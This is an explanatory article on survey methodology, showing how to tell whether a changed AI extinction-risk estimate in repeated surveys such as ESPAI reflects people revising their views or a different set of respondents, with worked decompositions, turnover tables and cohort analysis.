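# Telling belief change from a changed sample in repeated AI risk surveys

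## What a change between two AI risk surveys can mean

AI risk surveys collect people's estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Researchers have asked computer scientists, forecasters and the general public for these estimates, and several groups now repeat the question at intervals. The estimates are distinct from timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and from measures of concern, which record whether people feel worried about AI.

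When a later wave (one round of a repeated survey) gives a higher or lower figure than the last, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. Either can produce the same headline number. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. This poll measured worry rather than probability estimates, but the same problem applies. Some of the liberals of 2026 may have called themselves moderates in 2023, and many conservatives may have started worrying while a similar number stopped, so the figures don't establish that a fifth of liberals became worried or that individual conservatives kept their views.

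### Three claims about change

People who discuss a changed figure often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the average of the surveyed population moved, for example that AI researchers give a higher average estimate now than in 2022. This can be true even if no researcher revised an estimate, because students join the population when they publish their first papers and older researchers leave. Two comparable samples are enough to support this claim.

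Someone who says that researchers have become more worried usually means that the typical researcher has, which is a stronger claim than that the average rose. A change in one person's own estimate between two dates is called individual updating, and the average is a poor guide to it. Suppose 100 people all answer twice. If four of them raise their estimates by 50 points and the other 96 repeat their old answers, the mean goes up by two points, say from 10% to 12%.

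A claim about how many people revised their answers, such as "a third of researchers raised their estimates", is more specific still. The two surveys' averages are not enough to support it. Whoever makes the claim has to match each person's two answers, decide how large a revision counts, and allow for answers that would vary from day to day anyway.

### Four kinds of source

Whether anyone can check the stronger claims depends on what the organisers know about who answered.

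In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is one example. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers write to every author they can reach at leading AI publication venues. Some people may be in both samples, but nobody can match a person's two answers unless the organisers kept an identifier.

In a panel, researchers survey the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has this design. Each member has an identifier, so an analyst can find the matched respondents, the people whose answers can be linked across two waves. Assigning identifiers takes care. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied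 the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel of economists that began in 1968. They mention some evidence that its early administrators reassigned departed forecasters' numbers to new ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which took over in 1990, does not reuse numbers, but its staff still have to judge whether a forecaster who changes employer should keep the same number.

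A self-selected poll takes answers from anyone who responds to an open invitation, such as newsletter readers or conference attendees. The organisers often don't record who respondents are, and the same person may answer in both waves, in only one, or twice in the same wave. Many commercial pollsters keep a pool of registered volunteers, which they call a panel even though they draw a new sample from it for each poll. Unless the pollster matches accounts across polls, such a series works as a repeated cross-section drawn from a self-selected pool.

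On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users post probabilities under an account name and can revise them at any time, so the operator can keep a dated history of each user's forecasts. The public mostly sees a single combined forecast, whose contributors come and go. In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) found that such turnover can greatly affect how well the usual methods of combining forecasts perform.

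### Entry and exit

In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed announced that the outlook for American growth had weakened sharply in three months, according to 50 forecasters. The growth projection for the current quarter had dropped from 2.2% to 0.7%. Engelberg and colleagues point out that only 42 of the 48 forecasters who answered the previous quarter's survey answered this one. The other eight responses came from forecasters who had not answered the previous survey, and the bank did not mention the change in the panel.

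Their example uses four forecasters to show that a change in who responds can move the average. Two expect inflation of 4% and two expect 2%, so the average is 3%. Next quarter, all four hold the same views, but one of the low forecasters does not reply, and the average rises to 3.3%. If one of the high forecasters had not replied instead, it would have fallen to 2.7%.

The general rule for means takes a few lines of algebra. Call the people who answer both waves stayers, those who answer only the first leavers, and those who answer only the second joiners. Suppose that stayers make up the same share *a* of each wave. Write S₁ and S₂ for the stayers' mean estimates in the two waves, L for the leavers' mean and J for the joiners'. Each wave's mean M is then a weighted average:

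M₁ = *a*S₁ + (1 − *a*)L

M₂ = *a*S₂ + (1 − *a*)J

Subtracting one from the other gives

M₂ − M₁ = *a*(S₂ − S₁) + (1 − *a*)(J − L)

The change in the headline figure equals the stayers' change times their share of the sample, plus the gap between joiners and leavers times the share that turned over. Melitz and Polanec (2015) similarly split changes in an industry's productivity among firms that survive, enter and exit.

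In an invented example, 60% of each wave are stayers, and every stayer's estimate falls from 10% to 8%. The leavers averaged 10% and the joiners average 18%. The mean of the first wave is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10%, and the mean of the second is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 18 = 12%. Stayers contribute −1.2 points to the change and turnover contributes +3.2, so the published mean rises by two points although everyone who answered twice lowered their estimate. If the joiners averaged 13% instead, the two contributions would cancel, and the mean would stay at 10% even though 60% of the sample had cut their estimates by a fifth.

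The identity also gives a quick test of how much turnover could explain. If no stayer changed their answer, the gap between joiners and leavers must equal the whole change divided by (1 − *a*). For a two-point rise, that gap is 20 points when 90% of the sample stayed, five points when 60% stayed, and two points when the second sample is entirely new. In the 2008 case, stayers made up roughly 86% of each wave. If we treat the published figures as means, turnover alone could explain the fall only if the new forecasters predicted growth some ten points below those who had left. Professionals forecasting the same quarter are unlikely to differ that much, so most of the fall probably came from stayers revising their forecasts. In a repeated cross-section of AI researchers, where few or no respondents are known to be stayers, a modest difference between the samples is enough to account for the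 whole change.

The turnover term may include belief change as well as composition change, which is change in who is counted. Joiners who average 18% today may have held that view for years, or they may have averaged 10% until last month; nobody asked them in the first wave. Leavers may have changed their minds after leaving. Only the stayers' term is direct evidence of updating. In the illustration, the stayers now average 8%, but the leavers could average anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the current mean for the whole original sample could be anywhere from 4.8% to 44.8%.

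Narrowing that range requires assumptions. Engelberg and colleagues name two that would be enough, which are that the organisers recruit at random from a stable population and that people's decisions to answer are unrelated to their beliefs. They knew of no evidence for either in the economists' panel. They did find that differences between forecasters last for a while, with a correlation of 0.48 between forecasters' inflation expectations in surveys one year apart, fading to 0.11 after four years. When a forecaster is missing, the average therefore often loses a recognisable point of view. Of the 34 or so forecasters who took part in an average quarter, about nine were missing a year later and about ten others had appeared.

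### Net change and gross change

Even when the same people answer both surveys, changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023) define gross change as change at the level of individual sample members and net change as change in the aggregate. The standard tool for separating them is a turnover table, which crosses each person's first answer with their second. The numbers in the table below come from Katona (1960), in *Changes in Consumer Expectations and Their Origin*. The labels, which sort 100 people by whether their AI risk estimate is at least 10%, are illustrative.

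| | Second wave: 10% or more | Second wave: below 10% | First-wave total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave: 10% or more | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| First wave: below 10% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Second-wave total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Net change is five points, from 50 people at or above the line to 55. Gross change is 35 people, the 15 who dropped below the line plus the 20 who rose above it. With the same totals, if *x* people move down, *x* + 5 must move up, so the gross change is 2*x* + 5. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 45, the same five-point shift could mean that as few as 5% of people changed their answers or as many as 95%, the two extremes that Katona gives.

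An unchanged total is just as ambiguous. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. If the public were a fixed group, the 2023 and 2026 figures could mean that nobody changed their view or, equally, that 48% of adults stopped being mainly concerned while another 48% became so. Surveys from the years in between sometimes reveal part of the change. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so comparing only the first and last years would miss a fall and a recovery.

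Real panels fall between the extremes. *Panel Studies*, an encyclopedia article, reproduces the vote intentions of 760 people in Elmira, New York, in August and October 1948. The number of Democratic supporters barely changed, from 184 to 180, but 33 people had left and 29 had joined. Across the whole table of Republicans, Democrats and undecided voters, 18% of the panel changed their answer, about three times the net change. Most of those who changed had either become undecided or made up their minds, and only 23 people switched parties.

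The number of people counted as changing their minds also depends on how finely the analyst divides the answers. In Elmira, 84% of Republicans still intended to vote Republican in October. But when the researchers split supporters into strong and moderate, only 47% of the moderate Republicans were in the same category as in August. A probability from 0 to 100% is a far finer scale, so saying that some share of people "changed their estimate" means little without a threshold for how large a change counts.

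Katona argued that after widely shared news, a large net change probably means that most people who changed their views moved in the same direction. A small net change is harder to interpret, especially when a question calls for guesses, since many people will guess differently the second time. He was writing about consumers and the economy, but estimates of extinction risk also look more like guesses than settled facts. If his reasoning carries over, an unchanged AI risk figure is weak evidence that individuals kept the same estimates.

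### Why medians do not decompose

AI risk surveys often report medians, because a few very high answers can pull a mean upwards. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, for example, AI Impacts found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The entry-and-exit identity does not work for medians. The overall mean is the average of the group means, weighted by group size, but the overall median is the middle answer among all respondents, which the group medians do not determine.

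In an invented example of this failure, three stayers answer 5% and five leavers answer 10% in the first wave, so the overall median is 10%. In the second wave, the stayers again answer 5%, while two of the five joiners answer 5% and the other three answer 10%. The joiners and leavers therefore have the same median, 10%, and the identity applied to the group medians gives a predicted change of zero. The actual median falls from 10% to 5%, even though no stayer changed their answer. People who estimate small risks favor round numbers, which makes such jumps more likely.

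An analyst with matched respondents can avoid the problem by taking the median of their individual revisions, though this is not the same as the change in the median. Another option is to decompose the share of respondents at or above some threshold, such as 10%. The identity holds exactly for this share because it is a mean of zeros and ones, and the overall median crosses the threshold when the share crosses one half.

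### The order of checks

Checking possible explanations in a fixed order saves work, because a failure at an early check makes the later ones pointless. The first check is whether the surveys asked the same question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, but a careless reader could mistake the 22-point range for a trend. Closer wording can also mislead. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, but that figure does not belong in a series about AI because the question did not specify AI.

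The population surveyed can also change. In 2023, ESPAI's organisers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so a direct comparison with earlier surveys compares a broader group of researchers with a narrower one.

A survey can also show a false swing when people on one side become less willing to answer, even if the question and the population stay the same. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) documents a case from an opt-in poll of Xbox users during the contest between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. For two weeks after the first debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to respond, which produced most of an apparent surge to Romney. Adjusting for party as well as demographics removed more than half of the variation in Obama's support. A larger sample does not fix this. In the election data behind *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election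 Data* (2026), each state's sample is worth only about 12 to 24 respondents, however many people actually answered, and extra respondents from the same source add little.

A change that remains after these checks supports a claim about the population's average. Finding out how many people changed their views requires linking each person's answers across the surveys, because a comparison of averages can't show this. Engelberg and colleagues linked the answers of economists who responded both before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They drew an arrow from each person's earlier growth forecast to the later one, and nearly all the arrows pointed to lower growth.

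The last possible source of change is noise. Some people who move between cells of a turnover table misread the question, guessed, or were in a different mood the second time. Katona grouped these cases as misclassifications, and they occur even when nobody has learned anything new. Analysts can't treat the number of people who changed their answers as the number who changed their minds until they have estimated how common these cases are.

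## Comparing surveys that draw a new sample each time

ESPAI illustrates most of the difficulties of comparing one sample with another. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. In the three waves with published results, the median researcher gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. To check whether researchers' views stayed the same, an analyst can compare the questions, then compare the populations, then divide any remaining change among groups of respondents, and finally see how other answers in the same survey moved.

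### The waves of ESPAI

| Wave | Whom the organisers invited | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | All authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR in 2022 | 20,066, of which 18,459 reached a working address | 2,778 | 15% |
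| 2024 | Results still to come | | | |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which Grace and four colleagues published in 2018. The figures for the next two waves come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading machine learning conferences. The AAAI and IJCAI conferences cover a wider range of AI topics, and JMLR is a journal.

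The 2022 and 2023 waves differ in more than their venues. In 2022 AI Impacts invited only half the authors on its list because it was sharing the list with another research team. In 2023 it invited everyone whose address it could find and offered each respondent $50. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on both waves, that 73% of the people who started the survey finished it in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. AI Impacts puts its direct questions about extinction at the end, so the 2022 answers to them come from the more persistent respondents.

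AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for figures newer than those of 2023, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still listed them as "coming soon" in an FAQ it wrote after the journal article came out in October 2025. The published series therefore has three points, and only the last two include direct questions about extinction.

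### Step 1: Compare the questions

AI Impacts has used four questions about catastrophic outcomes, and one of them, the overall-impact question, has appeared in every wave. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

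The other three questions ask directly for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. In 2022 AI Impacts introduced a broad version, about future AI advances in general, and a loss-of-control version, about humans' inability to control future AI systems. In 2023 it added a version that limits the broad question to the next 100 years. The table gives medians and means, with the number of answers in brackets where AI Impacts reports it.

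| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | median 5%, mean 9% | median 5%, mean 14% (559) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704) |
| Extinction or disempowerment, broad version | – | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321) |
| Loss-of-control version | – | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661) |
| 100-year version | – | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655) |

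AI Impacts decides at random which direct version each respondent sees, so the groups answering different versions within a wave are comparable, and a difference between their answers comes from either the wording or chance. The loss-of-control version describes a narrower event than the broad version, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median was twice as high in both years. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the cause was either noise or the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general category it belongs to. The larger 2023 samples make noise a less convincing explanation. The means differed by 3.2 points that year, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, calculated from the spread of answers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of the article.

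A small change in wording had a larger effect than fourteen months did. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean of the broad version rose by 0.5 points and the mean of the loss-of-control version fell by 1.1. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Only 149 people answered the broad version in 2022, so the 95% confidence interval for its change is wide, from about −3.3 to +4.3 points. The averages could have moved by a few points in either direction without the change being detectable in this survey.

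Even when a question's wording stays the same, earlier questions can influence the answers to it. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023. It also had about half of the respondents rate their concern about eleven problems, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire first mentioned extinction. That may have affected answers to the overall-impact question, where the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts chose the half at random, so comparing their answers with everyone else's would show how much the new questions mattered. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing them.

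#### The answer format

The format in which people have to answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. Karger and colleagues (2023), whose results Grace and colleagues discuss, asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction from AI in different formats. In one, they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for an answer of the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than in the ordinary format. A reduction of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

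Because that format combined the examples with the "1 in X" scale, the comparison doesn't show which of them lowered the answers. AI Impacts doubts that the finding undermines its results. It points out that nobody else has reported such an effect, that a person with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give somewhat higher estimates, not much lower ones. These are reasonable arguments about whether 5% reflects what researchers believe, but they don't make it safe to compare surveys with different formats. ESPAI has always asked for percentages, so a format effect should largely cancel out between its waves. A comparison with a "1 in X" survey, however, could show an enormous fall in risk estimates even if nobody had changed their mind.

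ESPAI may also contain a smaller format effect. In 2023, respondents gave a mean of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes but 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment in the broad version of that question. The first figure should be higher, because "extremely bad" outcomes ought to include extinction and disempowerment, and because that question assumes high-level machine intelligence exists, which should make disaster more likely. Plausibly, people who divide 100% among five outcomes leave less for the worst one than people who give a single number. A journalist who compared the 14% from 2022 with the 16.2% from 2023 would report an increase that does not appear in the results of either question.

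#### Questions borrowed from other surveys

Researchers often reuse ESPAI's questions, and readers may be tempted to add the results to its series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects and selection among the main limitations of expert surveys, and both affect these comparisons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used a question adapted from ESPAI's broad version. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had added a qualification about AI developing "unimpeded" and replaced free numerical answers with ranges. The audience had also chosen to attend, and more than two years had passed, so the comparison can't show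 how much of the gap is due to the passage of time.

Surveys of the same population can still be hard to compare if their questions are worded differently. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors and recontacted the 2016 respondents, but they reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts warns against comparing the results with ESPAI's for this reason. The NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Placing that figure between the ESPAI waves gives a sequence of 5%, 2%, 5%, 5%, which would suggest that researchers became less worried and then more worried again.

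The same problem arises with policy questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. These results don't show that support for a slowdown rose, because the surveys asked different questions and may have reached different kinds of researcher. Someone can feel most optimistic about the current speed and still favor slowing the most advanced projects.

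### Why a median can stay at 5%

Even when the questions are the same, the median is a poor way to detect change. Small estimates cluster on round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median stays on one of them until enough answers have shifted, then jumps to the next. If we ignore the few answers in between, the median is 5% whenever at least half of the respondents answer 5% or more and fewer than half answer 10% or more.

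The overall-impact question shows how much answers can shift without changing the median. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome in 2022, compared with 38% in 2023. The difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so sampling chance is an unlikely explanation. The mean also fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years. In 2022, the median would have doubled if another 2% or 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%. In 2023, about 12% would have had to do so.

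The direct questions show the opposite case, in which a small difference doubles the median. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the broad version answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. Of those who saw the loss-of-control version, 51% answered 10% or more, and the median was 10%. If these had been results from successive years, a journalist could have reported that researchers' estimates had doubled, when the share answering 10% or more had grown by four percentage points.

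Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 answer 1%, 20 answer 5% and 35 answer 10%. The median is 5%. In the next wave, 14 of the people at 5% move up to 10%. That puts 49 people at 10%, but the median is still 5%. If two more follow them, it becomes 10%. Movement further up the scale doesn't affect the median. If the original 35 all went from 10% to 50%, the mean would rise by 14 points and the median would not change.

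This insensitivity also protects the median from errors. AI Impacts calculates that it would still be 5% even if roughly the least concerned tenth of respondents had dropped out or skipped the question. But the median could also stay the same if a tenth of the sample changed their minds. For comparisons over time, it is better to report the share of answers at or above several thresholds, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, together with the mean.

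### Step 2: Compare the populations

The most visible change in ESPAI's population came in 2023, when the survey added four venues. Comparing the 2022 sample with only those 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML removes the effect of this change. The comparison still includes researchers who had also published at one of the new venues, because they would have been eligible under the old rule.

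About 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues compared their answers with those of the rest. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence differed by a quarter of a year. For most tasks the gap was around half a year or less. It was larger for a few items, including six years for the automation of all occupations, which respondents placed about a century away. Grace and colleagues concluded that the two groups had similar opinions.

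However, this published comparison covers only timelines. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues word their conclusion more carefully, writing that opinions were similar "where we checked". Researchers at different conferences could agree about when advanced AI will arrive but disagree about how dangerous it will be. The organisers have the information to repeat the comparison for the extinction questions, and publishing the result would settle whether they do.

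Until then, we can calculate how different the new group would have to be to explain the whole fall. If NeurIPS and ICML authors still gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 14% in 2023, respondents from the new venues, who made up 42% of the sample, would have had to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9% (0.58 × 14 + 0.42 × 2.1 = 9). It is hard to believe that researchers who work on similar topics and agree so closely about timelines would differ that much. The new venues may have contributed to the fall, but they probably don't explain most of it.

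#### How fast the author pool turns over

Even when a comparison is restricted to the same venues, the people surveyed are largely a new group after a few years, because AI research has grown so quickly. ESPAI's invitations give a rough measure of this change. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, half of the pool came to about 4,271 people, so the whole pool had around 8,500. Even if every author from the first wave had published there again, at least four-fifths of the reachable authors in 2022 would have been new.

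With that much turnover, the rise in the mean from 9% to 14% between 2016 and 2022 is weak evidence that anyone became more worried. If the earlier authors had not changed their minds and still averaged 9%, newcomers averaging about 15% would account for the whole increase.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only fourteen months apart, which left less time for turnover, but their samples still had few people in common. No more than 738 people answered in 2022, so at most 27% of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 had also answered the earlier survey. The true share is probably far smaller. If all 738 had been invited again and had replied at the usual rate of 15%, about 110 people would have answered both times, or 4% of the 2023 sample. The real overlap could be higher, because some people answer surveys more readily than others, or lower, because some of the 2022 respondents will not have published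 at an eligible venue the following year.

The respondents' careers also suggest rapid turnover. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest and for how long. The median was five years. Many would have been studying other subjects, or not yet at university, when Grace ran the first wave.

### Step 3: Divide the change among groups

If the questions match but the populations differ, the analyst can estimate how much of a change comes from the mix of respondents. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations with different age structures. It works equally well for mean risk estimates and for the share of respondents whose estimates exceed a threshold.

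The analyst first sorts the respondents in both waves into the same groups, for example by the region where they studied. Let *p* be a group's share of the sample and *m* its mean estimate, with 1 and 2 marking the waves. The change in the overall mean is then

M₂ − M₁ = Σ (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2 + Σ (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The first sum is the composition part, which multiplies each group's change in share by its average estimate across the two waves. The second is the within-group part, which multiplies each group's change in estimate by its average share.

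Here is an illustration with two groups:

| | Share, first wave | Share, second wave | Mean, first wave | Mean, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 50% | 12% | 11% |
| Group B | 70% | 50% | 8% | 7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 9.0% |

The overall mean falls only from 9.2% to 9.0%. The composition part is +0.8 points (0.2 × 11.5 = 2.3 from group A and −0.2 × 7.5 = −1.5 from group B), and the within-group part is −1.0 (−1 × 0.4 from group A and −1 × 0.6 from group B). The average fell by one point in both groups, but the more worried group's larger share of the sample offset most of this fall, so the published figure would look stable.

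ESPAI provides a real example, with question versions in place of groups. If an analyst pools all the answers to the broad and loss-of-control versions, the mean extinction figure falls from 18.2% in 2022 to 17.3% in 2023. But AI Impacts gave the broad version, which gets lower answers, to 48% of this combined group in 2022 and 67% in 2023. Kitagawa's formula attributes about 0.75 points of the fall, or roughly four-fifths, to the different mix of versions and about 0.2 points to changes in the answers.

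#### Reweighting

Reweighting is another way to hold the mix constant. The analyst gives each respondent in the second wave a weight equal to their group's share in the first wave divided by its share in the second. In the two-group illustration, members of group A get a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and members of group B get 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The reweighted mean is 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 7 = 8.2%, compared with 9.2% in the first wave. This drop of one percentage point matches the within-group part of the decomposition.

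The results agree exactly because both groups' estimates fell by the same amount. If group A's estimate had fallen from 12% to 9% while group B's stayed at 8%, the fall attributed to belief change would be 0.9 points using the first wave's shares and 1.5 points using the second wave's. Kitagawa's formula, which averages the shares, gives 1.2 points. All three answers are valid, but an analyst who reports one should state which shares it uses.

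Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because a few people's answers count for more. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 100 respondents split evenly between weights of 0.6 and 1.4, this comes to 86, a loss equivalent to 14 people. The loss rises steeply when a group is rare in one wave and common in the other. If a group is missing from one wave altogether, reweighting can't correct for its absence. AI Impacts invited no one in 2022 who had published only at the four newer venues, so the analyst has to drop those people from the 2023 sample.

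#### Choosing the groups

Both methods adjust only for the characteristics the analyst includes. For ESPAI, region of undergraduate study is a good candidate. On the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues found a median of 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America, so a wave with more graduates of Asian universities would tend to give higher figures. Adjusting for whether respondents worked in industry or academia would change little, because the median was 5% in both groups.

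The characteristic most strongly related to risk estimates may be a poor choice for grouping respondents, because it can change along with their beliefs. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had given them little thought. Suppose that group A in the illustration consists of people who have thought a lot about these effects. Its share could grow from 30% to 50% because the second sample attracted different people, or because a fifth of researchers started thinking a lot about the subject after ChatGPT appeared and raised their estimates as a result. In the second case, the +0.8 points counted as composition in the formula would actually be belief change.

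The groups should therefore rest on facts that a change of opinion can't alter, such as where people studied or when they began their PhD. This limits how much an adjustment can achieve, because two samples that match on region, career stage and employer may still differ in temperament, or in how many friends the respondents have at AI safety organisations. Such differences end up in the within-group part, which is whatever remains after accounting for the characteristics in the analysis. The actual change in belief could be larger or smaller.

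### Cohort replacement

In every long-running survey, the makeup of the sample changes somewhat as younger people replace older ones. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is a group of people who were born or entered a profession around the same time. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a simple way to separate cohort replacement from change within cohorts, using only repeated cross-sections.

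His linear method starts with a regression on the answers from all waves:

estimate = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × cohort year

The coefficient *b*₁ measures how much estimates change per year within a cohort, and *b*₂ measures how much they differ between one cohort and the next. The change within cohorts is *b*₁ times the number of years between the waves, and the contribution of replacement is *b*₂ times the change in the average cohort year. The two should add up to roughly the total change. If they don't, the straight-line assumption fits poorly.

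The natural way to group AI researchers into cohorts is by the year they started their PhD. In an invented example, estimates fall by 0.5 points a year within each cohort, and each cohort's estimates are 0.2 points higher than those of the cohort that started a year earlier. The two surveys are six years apart, and the average starting year moves from 2009 to 2013. Change within cohorts lowers the mean by 3.0 points and cohort replacement raises it by 0.8, so the mean falls by 2.2. The fall in the mean therefore understates how much estimates fell within cohorts.

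ESPAI's 2023 results allow a rough estimate of the replacement effect. AI Impacts reports that 57.8% of all respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 54.4% of those with five or more years in their field and 48.0% of those with twenty or more. If about half of the respondents had at least five years' experience, roughly 61% of the newer half must have answered 5% or more. If newcomers replaced a tenth of the population in a year, and everyone who left had at least twenty years' experience, the overall share would rise by 0.1 × (61 − 48), or 1.3 points. That is far too small to explain the 2023 change in the share who answered 10% or more, which was a fall rather than a rise. Over six years in which most of the authors were new, the effect could add up to several points.

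This estimate treats the gap between newer and older researchers as a lasting difference between generations. The gap could also be an effect of experience. If researchers become less worried the longer they work in the field, today's newcomers will come to resemble the veterans. A single wave can't separate these explanations, and even several waves can't fully do so, because a person's years of experience always equal the survey year minus the year they started. Any estimate of *b*₁ and *b*₂ therefore depends on an assumption about the effect of experience.

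#### Why change within a cohort is not individual updating

The within-cohort part approximates how much people changed their minds only if the cohort keeps mostly the same members. This is sometimes a fair assumption in a national population, where people can join the cohort born in 1970 only by immigrating and leave it only by dying or emigrating. People join and leave a cohort of AI authors much more easily. Grace and her colleagues invite people who published at particular venues in the previous year, so a researcher who moves into management or product development drops out of the population, while someone from another field who publishes a first machine learning paper enters it.

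For example, suppose 100 people who started their PhDs in 2015 are active authors in the first wave. Of these, 60 give a risk estimate of 5% and 40 give 20%, so the mean is 11%. By the second wave, 30 of those who gave 5% have taken jobs where they no longer publish. The remaining 70 give the same estimates as before, but their mean is 13.6%, so the within-cohort change is +2.6 points.

Even in a closed cohort, the average would show only the net change. Dividing the sample into narrower groups doesn't solve this problem, because each wave still samples different people from every group.

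### Step 4: Use other answers as a comparison

Respondents answer many questions in the same session, so their other answers can help explain why the risk figures changed or stayed the same. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the equivalent date for the automation of all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116, but the medians of all the risk questions that AI Impacts repeated stayed the same.

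The timeline change passes the earlier checks quite well. Question wording has a large effect. In 2023, people who gave a year for a fixed probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a fixed year expected it in 34. AI Impacts divides respondents equally between these formats; a different mix could easily have produced a thirteen-year shift. Even the longer 2023 forecast is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The new venues made a difference of only months. Both waves also need to be processed in the same way, because the 2022 forecast moved from 2059 to 2060 when the organisers reran the older data through updated code.

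Region can't explain the shift either. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about eleven years earlier than everyone else. Even going from a sample with no such respondents to one made up entirely of them would move the date by only about eleven years, less than the observed thirteen. An unmeasured difference between the samples could still be responsible, but it would have to be very large. Most likely, many researchers who were active in both years came to expect advanced AI sooner, after a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

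Timelines shortened a lot while the risk medians stayed stable, which helps rule out some explanations of the results. Respondents were evidently not just repeating a conventional answer to every question, since their timelines changed. A large influx of people who expect both early AI and disaster is also less likely, because they would have raised the risk figures too.

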